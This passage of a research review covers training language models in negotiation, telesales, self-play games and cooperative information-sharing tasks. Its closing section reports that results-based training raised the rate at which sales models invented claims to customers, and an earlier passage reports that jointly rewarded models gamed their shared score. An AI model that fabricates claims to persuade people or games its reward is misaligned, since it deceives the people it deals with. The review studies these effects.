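The model trained with a fixed Qwen model reached agreement 30 percentage points less often with DeepSeek. The model trained with DeepSeek did just as well with GLM-5.2, which was not used in its training, but reached agreement with a copy of itself in fewer than half of the games. Training with a strong partner therefore prepares a model for some new partners but not others.

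In games with DeepSeek, the better of two IB-RL agents reached 98.4% and the other reached 92.7%, compared with 86.4% for the best one-sided training. IB-RL's lead is more impressive because the one-sided model had trained with DeepSeek itself. But IB-RL reduces the dependence on a familiar partner without removing it, since each agent did about 26 points worse with a copy of itself than with the other agent. When the two agents played together, agent 0 got 56% of the points it would have earned by taking every item, while agent 1 got 81%. They seem to have settled on an arrangement in which one usually gives way.

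Agreement rates also exaggerate the benefit, since a model that closes nearly every deal isn't necessarily the better negotiator. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, both IB-RL agents earned about 57% of their maximum points against DeepSeek, compared with 53% for the model trained on DeepSeek. GLM-5.2, with no special training, agreed with DeepSeek in only 84.4% of games but earned 62% because it got better terms when it did agree.

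In the other test, telesales, a sales model calls a customer, played by another model, who has shown interest in a car. It tries to get the customer to add a business contact on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Wang and colleagues describe the customer's budget as private, but their published prompts give the sales model a budget range. The prompts do hide the customer's worries, personality and patience from the sales model. During training, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewarded the sales model mainly for the outcome, and the customer model for behaving realistically.

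GPT-5.5 then played 500 new customers, each of whom received three calls. The 9B model trained with IB-RL succeeded at least once with 89.6% of them, compared with 84.6% for the best one-sided training. The success rates across all calls were about 59% and 53%, calculated from the published figures. Training with a mixture of three fixed models led to success with only 64.2% of customers, so variety among partners was not enough by itself.

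The two roles needed separate rewards. When both received the same reward, the sales model succeeded with only 38.0% of customers. During training, the two models had developed behaviors that raised their shared score but did not work on anyone else.

### Playing against oneself

A model can also play both sides, so that its opponent improves as it does. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SPIRAL* with three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn Poker, in which each player holds one hidden card. Training compares each result with the model's recent average for the same side of the same game, because moving first or holding different information can give one side an advantage.

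They also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its improvement on other tasks levelled off once it had found moves that beat Gemini. With self-play, the model won about half its games against a slightly older version of itself throughout training, as one would expect if both sides kept improving. Self-play on all three games also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight mathematics and reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%.

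The researchers tested their models on an unfamiliar game, Truth and Deception, against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The untrained base model won 49.6% of the time. Training on poker raised this to 81.6%, and training on negotiation raised it to 82.8%. Training on noughts and crosses, a useful control because it has no hidden information, raised it to 79.9%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning to reason and play coherently, rather than from practice with hidden information. The standard version of the model, trained to follow instructions, won 75.5% of the time. In the negotiation game, it won 46.2% of the time, while the model trained on that game through self-play won 39.1%.

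A study of a much smaller model separates playing validly from playing well. Huq and Madhyastha (2026), in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B on successful dialogue games. This is imitation rather than self-play. The score they report is

score = (% of games completed under the rules × quality of play) / 100

Imitating whole games raised the completion rate from 28.6% to 85.6% and quality from 41.7 to 53.5, so the score rose from 11.9 to 45.8. If quality had not improved, the score would still have reached 35.7.

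In later stages, the researchers split each game into single decisions, then added a few examples that a larger model had graded, or in which the model had to correct a faulty answer. This raised the quality of play to 68.6, while the completion rate stayed about the same. In the official test of the finished model, the score improved by 32.9 points on games like those used in training, but by only 6.5 on others. Much of what a small model gains from dialogue games may therefore be knowledge of particular formats and rules.

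### Rewards for telling and asking

Competitive games rarely reward a player for telling an opponent something useful. In October 2026, two groups of researchers trained models on cooperative tasks in which each team member knows only some of the facts.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, used tables in which several options have ratings of −1, 0 or +1 for attributes such as safety. The team has to find the option with the highest total. Each agent sees only part of the table and can state ratings or ask for missing ones. Because every statement refers to a particular cell, a program can record what each agent knows and calculate how likely the correct option, *y*\*, would look to it. The program adds these up as

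team surprisal = −Σ log₂ P(*y*\* | what agent *i* knows)

with the sum running over the agents. A statement is worth the amount by which it lowers this total. For example, if Agent 1 reveals Option A's safety rating and the probability of the correct option rises from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, the statement is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone knows is worth nothing.

The program needs the complete table to determine which option is correct and which statements are true, but it calculates each listener's probabilities from what that listener has been told. A statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker had evidence for it, so an invented statement that happens to be true earns a penalty. The agents also earn rewards for using what they learn when they privately choose an option and add up its ratings.

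The reward for a question is the amount by which a truthful answer would lower the surprisal, or zero if the answer would raise it. Counting losses as zero overstates the value of questions. Suppose two options look equally likely, and an answer will make one of them 80% likely. In four cases out of five, the correct option rises from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.68 bits. In the fifth, it falls to 20%, a loss of 1.32 bits. The average gain is therefore 0.28 bits, but the average reward is 0.54. This could encourage too many questions, although the researchers adjust the reward for repeated requests.

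Models rarely asked useful questions early in training, so the researchers added a few demonstrations whenever the program identified a question as the best move. Because the program uses the hidden ratings to score questions, these demonstrations may slightly reintroduce the problem with all-knowing teachers.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) this way. All three improved on each of seven tasks not used in training, including HiddenBench, the test in which groups choose an evacuation site. They also had higher total scores than models trained in the same environment but rewarded only for the team's final result. The trained models disclosed more private evidence and ignored their teammates' input less often. This is the best evidence so far that training can improve how models share information, because the seven tasks use ordinary language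 and look very different from a table of ratings.

The other study, *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), rewarded only the final decision. It used team problems built from contracts, financial filings, medical papers and software. In one problem, a team has to calculate payroll tax, but only one member knows how much a worker received. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the essential facts were spread over a team than when one model had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in longer documents.

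Training improved the teams' decisions. Teams with a coordinator developed a short routine for collecting everyone's information. In teams without one, members changed how often they took part and whom they chose to speak next. Park and colleagues traced the essential facts through the discussions and found that the increased participation made more of those facts available on one set of financial problems, but not on another set held out from training. Rewarding the final decision can therefore increase participation without reliably bringing out the missing facts.

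### Better models of the partner, or better tactics?

The table compares what each party had during training.

| Method | The actor | Its partner | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | Its own goal | A separate call to the same model, with its own goal | GPT-4, rating how far each character reached its goal |
| ToMA | Its own goal, according to the prompt | A fixed, larger model | Gemini, given each character's goal in turn |
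| IB-RL, bargaining | Its own item values | A second model, also learning, with its own values | A program that counts each side's points |
| IB-RL, telesales | Details of the customer's enquiry | A customer model, also learning, with a private profile | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a separate reward for each role |
| SPIRAL | Its own side of the game | The same model, playing the other side | The rules of the game |
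| Chen and colleagues | Part of a table | The same model, with other parts | A program with the whole table |
| TeamGym | Some of the facts | Team members with other facts | A checker, usually with a reference decision |

In every row, the actor works with partial information, so these methods avoid the main fault of training on scripts written with access to every character's information. The methods differ more in what they reward, and the models' behavior follows the reward fairly closely. Rewarding both characters' goals produced compromise, giving a reward only when the characters reached a deal produced more deals, and rewarding informative messages produced more disclosure.

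None of these rewards depends on whether the actor has the right idea about its partner. The reward in Chen and colleagues' study comes closest, because a statement's value depends on what the listeners already know. Even there, an agent could do well by stating everything in its briefing that nobody has mentioned yet. This is a good habit for a cooperative team, and agents in HiddenBench often fail because they lack it. But it requires only remembering the conversation, and a human-resources officer who did this would reveal the employee's leave they have to keep secret.

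A more direct test would give the partner one of two hidden goals and keep the conversation identical until the partner says something that reveals which one it has. A model that infers goals should behave differently in the two versions only after that point, while a model that has become more agreeable would make much the same offers in both. Researchers could also compare ToMA's written guesses with the partners' actual goals, which would require no new conversations.

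Until someone runs such tests, better tactics and manners are the simpler explanation for most of the gains in role play and bargaining. ToMA offers some evidence for the alternative, because training on guesses helped the 7B model more than training on replies. Better tactics are still useful, since a negotiator can do well without a detailed picture of the other person's mind, as Moore and colleagues' persuasion game showed.

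### Persuasion and deception

The telesales experiment suggests that training for results can encourage dishonesty. The 9B sales model's rate of invented claims was 2.5% before reinforcement learning, when it had learned only from real calls, and 8.5% after IB-RL. Training against fixed partners had a similar effect, with rates between 8.5% and 13.5%. With IB-RL, the 4B model's rate rose from 10.3% to 28.6%, although its success rate with customers also rose from 4.8% to 53.4%.

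These figures probably miss many falsehoods. Under its published instructions, the auditing model counts only claims that contradict a recorded fact, such as a wrong mileage, and excludes claims about details the record doesn't mention. Still, selling well doesn't seem to require inventing things. GLM-5.2, which had no sales training, succeeded at least once with 85.4% of customers and had a falsehood rate of 3.8%.

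In role play, the character's goal matters as much as the model's skill. In one SOTOPIA scenario, a character wants to injure somebody and a friend tries to prevent it. Wang, Yu and colleagues examined nine conversations for each model and role. When playing the friend, their model proposed more alternatives to violence after both stages of training than GPT-4 did. But when playing the attacker after the first stage, it used 7.5 toxic words on average, up from 3.6 for the untrained model, and still went ahead with the plan every time it stayed engaged. After the second stage, it used 0.9 toxic words on average and went ahead 44% of the time.

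Developers can use training rewards to discourage some kinds of lying. The penalty for invented ratings in Chen and colleagues' environment works because a program has access to every true value. The telesales researchers had a record of each car and a model that could check claims against it, but they describe using this check only after training. Adding it to the sales model's reward would discourage false statements about mileage or price, but not true statements chosen to frighten the customer.
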